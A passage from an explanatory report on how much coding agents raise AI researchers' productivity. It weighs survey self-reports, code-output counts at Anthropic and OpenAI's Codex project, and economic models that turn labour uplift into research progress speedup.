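METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking this is because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for the tendency to overestimate. If so, other respondents' answers are too high. But METR's staff may have overcorrected, or do work in which AI helps less.

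METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted the claims of two more because their descriptions did not fit what agents could do, and it lacked the information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value.

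The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who finish a long survey about AI may be unusually interested in AI. If so, they probably pushed the medians up, and 2 is more likely to be too high than too low for technical workers in general.

### How a tenfold saving can add little value

When people work three times as fast but produce at most twice the value, METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) attributes such gaps to task substitution. Vera's dashboard was a small example. The effect is easiest to see when AI helps only with tasks that someone used to skip.

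Omar, a hypothetical researcher, works 40 hours a week, and each hour of his usual work is worth one point. Every week, four optional jobs come up, such as tidying old scripts or building a tool for viewing results. Each would take 20 hours by hand and is worth five points. Without AI, Omar skips them all because 20 hours of his usual work are worth 20 points, and his week is worth 40 points in total.

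He then gets an agent that makes the optional jobs ten times as fast but does not help with his usual work. Each optional job now takes two hours. Two hours of usual work are worth only two points, so it makes sense for him to do all four jobs and spend the rest of the week as before.

| | Time spent | Time by hand | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual work | 32 h | 32 h | 32 points |
| Four optional jobs | 8 h | 80 h | 20 points |
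| Total | 40 h | 112 h | 52 points |

Omar is ten times as fast at the tasks he uses AI for. Without AI, the work he does in a 40-hour week would take 112 hours, so he is 2.8 times as fast overall. But his value uplift is only 52 ÷ 40, or 1.3.

The difference depends on how much the optional jobs are worth. Omar used to skip them, so each must be worth less than the 20 points he could have earned in the same time. If they were worth almost 20 points each, his week would be worth almost 112 points and his value uplift would be close to 2.8. If they were worth just over two points each, he would still choose to do them, but his week would be worth barely more than before. The time savings are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to tell which case he is in. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that savings on new tasks can overstate the gain in value without limit.

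One of them cites his own experience of building personal apps, which he started doing when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken him months, so the time saved is large. But he had built almost none before, even after earlier AI tools made it easier, which suggests the apps were never worth much to him.

The same tenfold saving is worth much more on work that people already do. If the agent had sped up half of Omar's usual work instead, he could finish his old 40-hour week in 22 hours, and his value uplift would be at least 40 ÷ 22, or about 1.8. To interpret a large time saving at a frontier lab, we therefore need to know how much of the work its researchers would have done anyway.

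### What 5,305 coding sessions showed

METR encountered the same problem when it measured time savings among its own staff. It collected transcripts of 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven technical employees ran in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. METR compared this estimate with the time the employee spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message to the agent.

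The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold for one employee to about 13-fold for another. The employee with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while most of the others usually ran only one. METR assigned tasks one at a time in its trials, so the results may leave out some of the benefit of running several agents at once.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the employees had become. There are several reasons why the true gain should be lower:

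- People did things they would otherwise have skipped. METR asked about eight pull requests by one employee, and about 47% of the estimated manual time was for work that he or she would not have done without AI. In Anthropic's 2025 staff study, the equivalent share of Claude-assisted work was 27%.
- The transcripts cover only work done with the agent, and people probably gained less on the rest of their work.
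- The model probably overestimated the manual time. In most of the 34 cases that METR checked, its estimate was higher than the human one, and specialists are quicker at their own work than a typical experienced engineer.

METR's count of employees' time may also inflate the savings, because it would leave out 20 minutes spent reading the agent's code without typing a message. The limit is "soft" because these employees also used AI outside Claude Code, where it could in principle have helped them even more, though METR thought this unlikely.

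When METR asked several of the employees how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, their estimates were all lower than the model's. People who know the evidence on overestimation can evidently make more cautious estimates than an automated method does. Even so, the fourfold figure that Anthropic's researchers gave two months later is well within METR's range, so it could be accurate as a measure of time saved.

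### Do the results carry over to frontier labs?

Lab staff's most important advantage over the people in these studies is probably better models. The best model in METR's first trial was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas the Anthropic employees who reported a twelvefold gain in October 2026 had an unreleased model. For the developers in both trials, the measured speedup rose from below 1 to 1.22 within about a year, despite the second trial's bias against AI. Another improvement by the same factor would bring it to about 1.8, although the intervals are too wide to establish a trend.

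Labs can also give their staff more agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that a large organization can spend millions of dollars a year on these tools, which few open-source developers could match. Lab staff have had more practice, too. Only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before. The developers did not improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it, but that is far less experience than a year of daily work with agents.

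Lab codebases may also suit AI better than the mature, strictly reviewed projects in METR's 2025 trial. A commenter on the trial pointed to a former OpenAI employee's account of a large shared codebase that had no uniform guidelines and that many recent hires did not know well. Researchers also write a lot of code for use in a single experiment, and it doesn't have to meet the standards of software that other people will maintain for years.

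Other factors make the gains at labs smaller. Lab researchers often wait for experiments to run, which was rarely a problem for the developers in METR's trials. Engineers who maintain a lab's main training code probably know it as well as METR's developers knew theirs. They also have good reason to check an agent's changes carefully, since an error could ruin an expensive run. Microsoft had capable staff and recent agents in early 2026, but the gain there was only about 25%.

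The commenter also argued that averages could be misleading, because a few people account for much of the progress in research. If AI greatly accelerated even a few of them, a lab might speed up far more than its average employee does. This could happen only if the people who gain most from AI are also the ones whose work matters most, and none of these studies tested whether they are.

The measured speedups are therefore a poor guide to what lab staff can do with newer models. The evidence about self-reports probably applies better to those models, because task substitution continues as models improve.

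The highest median value uplift that METR's respondents reported in early 2026 was 2, which is probably an overestimate. Redwood Research's rule of thumb is that doubling the pace of research takes a labour uplift of a little over 5. As a rough estimate, for a lab to have doubled its pace by then, AI would have had to help its whole staff more than two and a half times as much as it helped these workers. The gap may have narrowed since, because models improved quickly during 2026, but METR has not published a newer survey of this kind.

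## What does the growth in code output say about researchers' productivity?

Surveys depend on people's impressions, but a lab can count the code its engineers produce. Anthropic's counts have grown even faster than its staff's estimates of their own productivity. In July 2026 Kwa used one of these counts to estimate labour uplift at Anthropic, and concluded that coding agents alone had probably raised it above 2. His conclusion depends on how much of a researcher's work was coding before AI, and on whether the extra code is as valuable as the code engineers were already producing.

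### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents could work alone for longer. Kwa puts output at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic probably had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and at 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when it had Mythos Preview.

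By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, counting only merged code. The company's leaders have said 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The same ambiguity caused disagreement in 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was then writing about half of the lines Anthropic merged, but probably closer to 90% of code that was at all useful, including scripts that run only once.

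Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce very low-value code.

If an engineer merged eight times as much code in 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Yet people now write very little code by hand. Anthropic explains that it cannot identify all the code Claude wrote, and that the remainder includes automatically generated files. Some of the lines counted may therefore have taken nobody any effort.

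Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones, which improves the software but counts as a loss when productivity is measured in lines of code.

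Anthropic does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding. Many of its staff also think that Claude's code, which was worse than human code in late 2025, had become about as good by May 2026. They consider code good if it works and other engineers can understand and build on it, but such code may still not have been worth writing.

Other counts have grown less. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported that engineers were merging 67% more pull requests per day as more of them started using Claude Code. The company considers pull requests an incomplete measure but a close proxy for what engineering teams care about, such as shipping features and fixing bugs. By then, lines of code per engineer had grown to about 2.5 times the old level. If the two figures cover the same period, the average pull request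 had become about 50% longer.

### OpenAI's Codex repository

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tried to measure how much work code represents instead of how long it is. It studied the public repository of OpenAI's Codex from April 2025 to mid-June 2026. Nearly 500 accounts had contributed, and Epoch focused on 41 core contributors who had permission to change the code directly.

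Three AI models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need to reproduce each merged pull request without AI. Epoch instructed them to consider the difficulty of a change as well as its size, since a short piece of subtle logic can take longer to write than a long mechanical edit. Epoch then divided the median estimate evenly among the days people had worked on the pull request and added up each person's hours for each day.

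| Quarter | Days of work by core contributors | Share with 12 or more estimated hours | Share with 24 or more estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column covers days on which a contributor merged more work than a skilled engineer could do by hand in 24 hours without sleep. Such days became about four times as common between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but the 2025 figure is based on only two days. The rise from about 1% in late 2025 is based on far more data, and it came in the same months that Anthropic's line counts rose most steeply.

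Very large outputs were still unusual in the second quarter of 2026, when three days in four contained less than 12 hours of estimated work. AI may still have helped a lot on those days, because the contributors may also have been reviewing code, attending meetings or working on private projects.

The estimates are rough. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, although the models ranked pull requests by size in largely the same order. Epoch adapted its method from METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), in which a model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human ones. But METR gave its model transcripts of the work, whereas Epoch gave its models mainly the finished changes, so METR's comparison does not validate Epoch's estimates. Epoch also had to infer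 working days from the dates on which people saved their code, so an engineer who worked for three days and saved everything on the third would appear to have worked for only one.

Epoch treats its results as an upper bound on time saved because of task substitution. The study is good evidence that AI's contribution to this project grew in 2026, but it does not show the average speedup for the engineers, let alone for OpenAI's researchers.

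### From code to labour uplift

Producing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa models a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He assumes that AI speeds up only the code. Besides the labour uplift, U, the model has four quantities:

- β, the coding share, is the fraction of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable.
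- g, the coding speedup, is how many times as much code they produce in an hour of coding.
- M, the code multiple, is how many times as much code they produce in total. For Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 it was 8.
- σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily more code can make up for less of other work. When coding becomes g times as fast, the most productive ratio of code to other work rises by a factor of g^σ.

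If coding becomes ten times as fast, the best ratio of code to other work rises about threefold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, tenfold if it is 1, and a hundredfold if it is 2.

The coding speedup and the code multiple can differ because researchers may change how they divide their time. An hour of coding now produces more code, but each additional line is worth less because the researcher has no more ideas or results to combine it with. If the elasticity is exactly 1, these effects cancel. An hour of coding is then worth as much as before relative to an hour of other work, so she has no reason to change her schedule. She moves time to other work if the elasticity is lower, because she soon has all the code she can use, and spends more time coding if it is higher, because code can replace much of the other work.

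The case with an elasticity of 1, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, has a simple formula. The researcher codes for as many hours as before, so her code multiple equals her coding speedup, and her other work stays the same. Her labour uplift is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this gives √8, or about 2.83. The same square-root rule gave Vera, the hypothetical researcher, her uplift of 2.

For any other elasticity, Kwa uses a more general formula:

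U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Anthropic has not published its coding speedup, but we can work it out from the code multiple. If researchers divide their time in the best way, their coding hours change by a factor of (g/U)^(σ−1). Multiplying this by the speedup gives the total increase in code:

M = g × (g/U)^(σ−1)

Once we know M and choose β and σ, the two equations determine g and U. For example, at an elasticity of 2, a coding speedup of 4.83 gives an uplift of 0.5 × 4.83 + 0.5, or about 2.91. The code multiple is then 4.83 × 4.83 ÷ 2.91, which is 8. The table applies the model to a researcher who used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code and now produces eight times as much.

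| Elasticity | Coding speedup | Hours on code now | Hours on other work now | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 7 | 33 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 33 | 7 | 2.91 |

The three researchers spend their weeks very differently, but their uplifts are almost the same. The first researcher's agent is extremely fast, and she benefits mainly by gaining 13 hours for other work. The third's agent is much slower, but she can use nearly everything it produces. Because we fixed the total at eight times as much code, a faster agent must come with code that is harder to use, and the two effects roughly offset each other.

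They offset each other this closely by coincidence. For elasticities near 1, the effect of a small change in elasticity is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is about 7.4, close to Anthropic's figure.

### How much depends on the inputs?

Kwa's result therefore depends little on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI research. It depends much more on the coding share, which Kwa says he is very uncertain about. The next table applies the simple formula to different coding shares and different amounts of code that is as valuable as earlier code.

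| Code multiple, counting only code as valuable as before | Coding share 0.3 | Coding share 0.5 | Coding share 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

If all the new code is as good as the old, the uplift exceeds 2 when researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding. If only half of the new code is as good, that threshold rises to half of their time. Someone who thinks that Anthropic's researchers spent 30% of their time coding before 2025 can accept the rest of Kwa's model and still conclude that their uplift was below 2.

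If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the central figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22, but it would no longer be an estimate for coding agents alone.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. He assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code was the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so low-stakes code written 27 times faster would mean high-stakes code written three times faster. He also assumed that neither kind can easily replace the other. The uplift is then 2.33 if low-stakes code used to take up 90% of coding time, and 2.66 if it took up 30%. Kwa considers shares outside that range implausible, and his overall estimate for coding agents is about 2.5.

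### What if other work is a strict bottleneck?

At an elasticity of zero, code cannot replace any other work, which Kwa compares to left and right shoes. If a researcher used to spend half of her 40-hour week on code and an agent now writes it instantly, she can do twice as much other work. She then needs twice as much code, and any more would be useless.

Her uplift can therefore never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − β), which is 2 for a coding share of 0.5 and about 1.4 for a share of 0.3. With a coding share of 0.5 and an agent that codes eight times as fast as she did, she could do her old 40-hour week's work in 22.5 hours, an uplift of about 1.8.

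If a strict bottleneck existed and researchers used their time well, their code output, like the uplift, could at most double. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code as before, which Kwa takes as evidence against a strict bottleneck. Even with an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold increase would require agents to make coding 114 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. He thinks coding is actually less than 23 times as fast and takes more than 17% of researchers' time, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5.

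A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that the argument can be reversed, since the line count is compatible with either starting assumption. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time well and infers that the bottleneck cannot be strict. A sceptic who is confident that the bottleneck is strict would infer that researchers do not divide their time well, and that at least six of every eight lines they now merge are surplus.

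Independent evidence suggests that bottlenecks matter. In *Writing vs shipping code*, Demirer finds that AI's large effect on writing code shrinks at later stages of software production, because people still have to review the changes and launch the finished apps. Anthropic is short of human reviewers, and it also reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. None of this shows that the bottleneck is strict. Information about how researchers now spend their time would be more useful for judging that. In Kwa's model, they would still spend about half their time coding if the elasticity were 1, but only about a sixth if it were 0.5.

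### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

The objections Kwa takes most seriously are to the figure of 8. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use it. A middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. The version of Kwa's model with high- and low-stakes code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

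Kwa doubts that longer code accounts for more than about a factor of two of the growth. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models do not seem to write much wordier code than Opus. The later rise to eight times the old level must then have come mostly from something else. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that people still use the models in the same way. As Kwa acknowledges, researchers whose agents write code very quickly may no longer have time to read it, and code that nobody reads can become bloated.

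One forum commenter guessed that AI produces 50% to 100% more lines than people do for similar functions, counting unnecessary tests and the instruction files that people write for agents. The commenter expected the problem to be worse in research, where people have less reason to tidy code than in a product that others must maintain.

People also write code that does something new but hardly matters, because writing it now takes little effort. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a tool to display how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. His model already allows for some of this. With an elasticity of 1 and a coding share of 0.5, the last line a researcher adds at eight times her old output is worth about 35% as much as a line was before. Low-value code undermines the estimate only if there is more of it, or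 if it is worth less, than the model predicts. Kwa thinks the uplift could fall below 2 if a lot of the new code were worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

He also suggests a minimum value for such code. If a researcher spends an hour on a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the tool must be worth at least an hour of ordinary work, or 4% of the time it would have taken. But that minimum is so low that, if most of the new code is of this kind, the growth in output could still greatly overstate the gain in productivity.

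This reasoning also assumes that researchers build such tools to advance their research. They may instead build them because working with agents is fun or because their employer encourages it. A subtler incentive, raised in the same forum discussion, is that even if Anthropic does not reward people for lines of code, it publishes the totals, and staff can see that the company is proud of them.

Discarded experiments are harder to value. Another participant, who builds software with agents, reported that the agents let them test many more product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before. A failed experiment can still be useful because it rules something out. But researchers probably test their most promising ideas first, so eight times as much experimental code would normally lead to fewer than eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic's count also leaves out scripts that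 people run once and never merge, which may make up much of a research project's code. The count could therefore understate the growth in experimental code while overstating the value of the code it includes.

The count also covers the whole company. One commenter thought most of the extra code was probably for products such as Claude Code. That code may be well worth writing without bringing the next model any closer. Kwa agrees that research would have accelerated less if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research. Anthropic's average also includes everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so it can change as people start or stop contributing. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to have distorted the result much.

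Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agreed that AI could plausibly double what an individual researcher gets done, but thought Kwa had drawn too strong a conclusion from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. With a coding share of 0.5, that gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worried more than Kwa did about which people the count covers.

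Kwa and Rush could agree on every equation and still disagree about whether the uplift from coding agents in the second quarter of 2026 was above 2. With coding shares between 0.3 and 0.5, and a real increase in code between 2.5-fold and eightfold, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.8. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is towards the top of that range, but he does not think an uplift of this size would double the pace of progress, which also depends on compute.

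### From eightfold to 45-fold

Anthropic reported a much larger figure in the prospectus for its planned public share offering. It said the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions in September. By then Anthropic had trained several successors to Mythos Preview.

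If the two figures count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, but they may not. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes, and it does not disclose how much of the code goes into use without human corrections. It also says that nobody outside the company has verified some of its operating metrics. Infobae relays the observation that the figures also serve as advertising, because Anthropic sells the agent that writes the code.

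With a coding share of 0.5 and an elasticity of 1, a 45-fold increase would imply an uplift of 6.7. Kwa's estimate for an eightfold increase happened to depend little on the elasticity, with an uplift of 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.91 at an elasticity of 2. For a 45-fold increase, the uplift would be 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 12.2 at an elasticity of 2. An uplift of 3.7 would also require agents to have made coding about 550 times as fast, which is hard to believe. So either code can replace other research work fairly easily, or a large part of the new code does little for research.

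The sceptical reading now requires a much bigger discount on the value of the new code. For the uplift to be only 2, with a coding share of 0.5 and an elasticity of 1, the new code would have to be worth at most four times the old output in total, or about 9% as much per line. That is low, but not absurd for code that agents produce faster than anyone can read it. The larger figure makes an uplift above 2 more likely than it was in the second quarter, but it does not make the uplift five times as large.

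Line counts also miss more and more of what agents do. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Code per engineer rose only about eightfold between the first and third quarters, if the counts are comparable. The number of engineers also grew, but far too little to explain the difference. Some of the additional use went into running experiments, preparing training data and testing models, and a count of merged code would not capture most of that work.

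## How much faster does research go when engineering speeds up?

Kwa's formula puts the labour uplift from coding agents at Anthropic at about 2.5 in mid-2026, but research also needs inputs other than labour. Researchers differ widely on how much labour uplift speeds up progress. To double its pace, a lab would need an uplift of a little over 5 under Greenblatt's rule of thumb and about 40 under Anthropic's estimate.

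### Why faster staff speed up progress by less

Experiments use a great deal of labs' compute, and faster coding does not add to the supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Large training runs also take calendar time. Suppose a team spends one month preparing a run that lasts three. If agents make the preparation four times as fast, the project takes 3.25 months instead of four, which is only 1.23 times as fast. Labs recover some of the lost time by running several projects at once, but a team that needs the results of one run to design the next still has to wait.

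Agents may not help much with choosing what to try, either. Cunningham and colleagues warn that people could become the bottleneck if agents lack the "taste" for this part of research. A labour uplift already accounts for this problem because it covers everything the staff do, but a figure for engineering alone does not. A lab also can't solve the problem just by running more agents. The economist Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* (2026) that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may depend on how well a lab can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

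Ideas also get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the same effort brings less progress later. This affects how long a speedup lasts more than how large it is at first.

### A simple formula

Economists describe how inputs combine to produce an output with a production function. A common one, the Cobb-Douglas form that Kwa used for code and other work, can also combine labour and compute:

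Progress speedup = U^a × C^(1 − a)

U is the labour uplift, C is the factor by which AI changes the compute available for research, and a is the labour exponent, a number between 0 and 1. If AI doubled both labour and compute, the pace of research would double. Faster programming alone leaves C at 1, so the speedup is U^a.

If the exponent is 0.4, for example, raising the labour uplift by 10% raises the pace of progress by about 4%. A labour uplift of 1.55 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.55^0.4, or about 1.19, and an uplift of 4 speeds it up by a factor of about 1.74. Doubling the pace requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7.

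One way to estimate the exponent is from how labs spend their money. If an extra dollar on staff brought more progress than an extra dollar on chips, a sensible lab would move money from chips to staff until an extra dollar brought the same progress on either. Cunningham and colleagues show that labour's share of research spending then equals its exponent. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With an exponent of one third, doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of 8.

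Other work has used much higher and lower exponents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in official US statistics. At that exponent, an uplift of 2.7 would be enough to double the pace of research. But the statistics cover research of every kind, and few other fields spend as much on computing as AI labs do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms. This amounts to an exponent of zero, so faster staff would make no difference. They chose this partly to simplify their model, so it is better seen as a limiting case than as an estimate.

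### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt made his first estimate in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which he wrote just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. He guessed that AI was making research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. He counted deciding what to build and meeting with other engineers as engineering, along with writing code. He noted that agents' code is often sloppier and that people understand it less well, but thought this mattered less in research, where many experiments are small and self-contained.

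He estimated the speedup in progress at only 1.15 or 1.2 times. Engineering is just part of research labour, and labour is just one input to better algorithms. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

After the announcement he put the uplift at about 1.75 for research engineering and 1.55 for all labour, though with low confidence. The rule he gives in his later Redwood Research post has two steps:

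Algorithmic speedup = U^0.55

Progress speedup = ⅔ × algorithmic speedup + ⅓

The final third stands for progress from larger training runs, which he assumes AI does not speed up. A labour uplift of 1.55 makes algorithms improve about 1.27 times as fast, which gives a progress speedup of about 1.18. The simple formula with an exponent of 0.4 gives almost the same result. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

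Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies all three exponents to his own estimate of labour uplift, Kwa's estimate, and the answers Anthropic's staff gave in March and October 2026.

| Labour uplift | Progress speedup, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
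| 4 (staff, March) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 (staff, October) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Uplift needed to double progress | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

If Greenblatt is right about labour uplift in April, no plausible exponent brings the pace of progress anywhere near double. But the exponent matters a great deal for the larger uplifts that people have claimed since.

The two-thirds share for algorithms is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, measured by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given level of ability. The lowest estimate, 1.5-fold a year, is for small models. The others range from 2.5-fold for the main phase of training at the largest scale to tenfold for everything that goes into a model. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Since these factors multiply, algorithmic growth of 2.5-fold to tenfold accounts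 for about 38% to 60% of the combined growth. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling progress would then require an uplift of about 10 at the 38% share, or about 6 at 60%.

### Anthropic's own conversion

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also combined the reported fourfold uplift in staff productivity with its best estimate of how progress responds to researchers' output, and estimated that progress sped up by a factor of less than 2. Anthropic said the other key input is compute, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale before they can rely on them.

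The card does not disclose the estimate itself, but we can infer it from Anthropic's view that a doubling would take a roughly 40-fold uplift. If 40^a equals 2, the exponent a is about 0.19, about half the illustrative value of 0.4. A labour uplift of 4 would then make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. An uplift of 12 would make it only about 1.6 times as fast, so the October answers would fall short of a doubling even if they were exactly right.

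The discrepancy with Greenblatt may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic could have built a discount for exaggerated survey answers into its conversion. If a reported 40 corresponded to an actual labour uplift of 8, the exponent would be a third. That would match the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. As Greenblatt understands it, that model also requires an uplift of about 8 for a doubling.

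### What if labour cannot make up for compute?

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that labour and compute are moderately good substitutes. More careful planning can always make up for fewer experiments, although ever more of it is needed. A more general formula lets the elasticity of substitution vary. Here it describes how easily staff effort can replace compute, whereas in Kwa's model it described how easily code could replace a researcher's other work. With σ for the elasticity, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ, the formula is

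Progress speedup = [a × U^ρ + (1 − a)]^(1/ρ)

An elasticity of 0.5 describes a project in which staff work and waiting for chips don't overlap. Suppose staff work takes 40% of the project's time and waiting for chips takes the other 60%. If staff become four times as fast, their work shrinks to 10% of the original time, so the project takes 70% as long as before and goes about 1.43 times as fast. Even if staff work took no time, the wait for chips would limit the speedup to 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

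| Elasticity | Speedup if labour uplift is 1.55 | If 4 | If 12 | Uplift needed to double progress | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.21 | 2.01 | 4.27 | 4.0 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.74 | 2.70 | 5.7 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.19 | 1.66 | 2.34 | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 1.58 | Impossible | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Impossible | 1 |

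All the rows use a labour exponent of 0.4. At an uplift of 1.55, the elasticity makes almost no difference unless it is close to zero, but at an uplift of 12, whether progress has doubled depends on it.

### What the labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how labs split their spending between staff and compute. An elasticity of 2 means that when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, labs use 2% more compute per employee. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, so if the two are good substitutes, labs should have greatly increased the compute they used per employee.

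The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would make compute a weak bottleneck. But Whitfill and Wu also tried a model in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the lab's largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though compute has become cheaper. In this model the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace these experiments at all.

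The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio to every lab and year, based on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for experiments is much higher, at 90%, though the two may draw the line between research and training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because it assumes that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed.

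Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first model's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Although that elasticity is within the margin of error of 1, it no longer supports the claim that labour can easily replace compute. The second model's estimate stayed close to zero in most variations.

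Both of them helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which a year later called their findings inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the wider debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. The estimates therefore allow almost any answer, from a doubling of the pace of research at an uplift of 4 to no speedup.

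### Do experiments have to be large?

The two models disagree because they assume different sizes for a useful experiment. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson treats whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux. If they do, a lab short of chips can run many small tests. If they don't, faster staff will soon run out of chips for the large tests they need.

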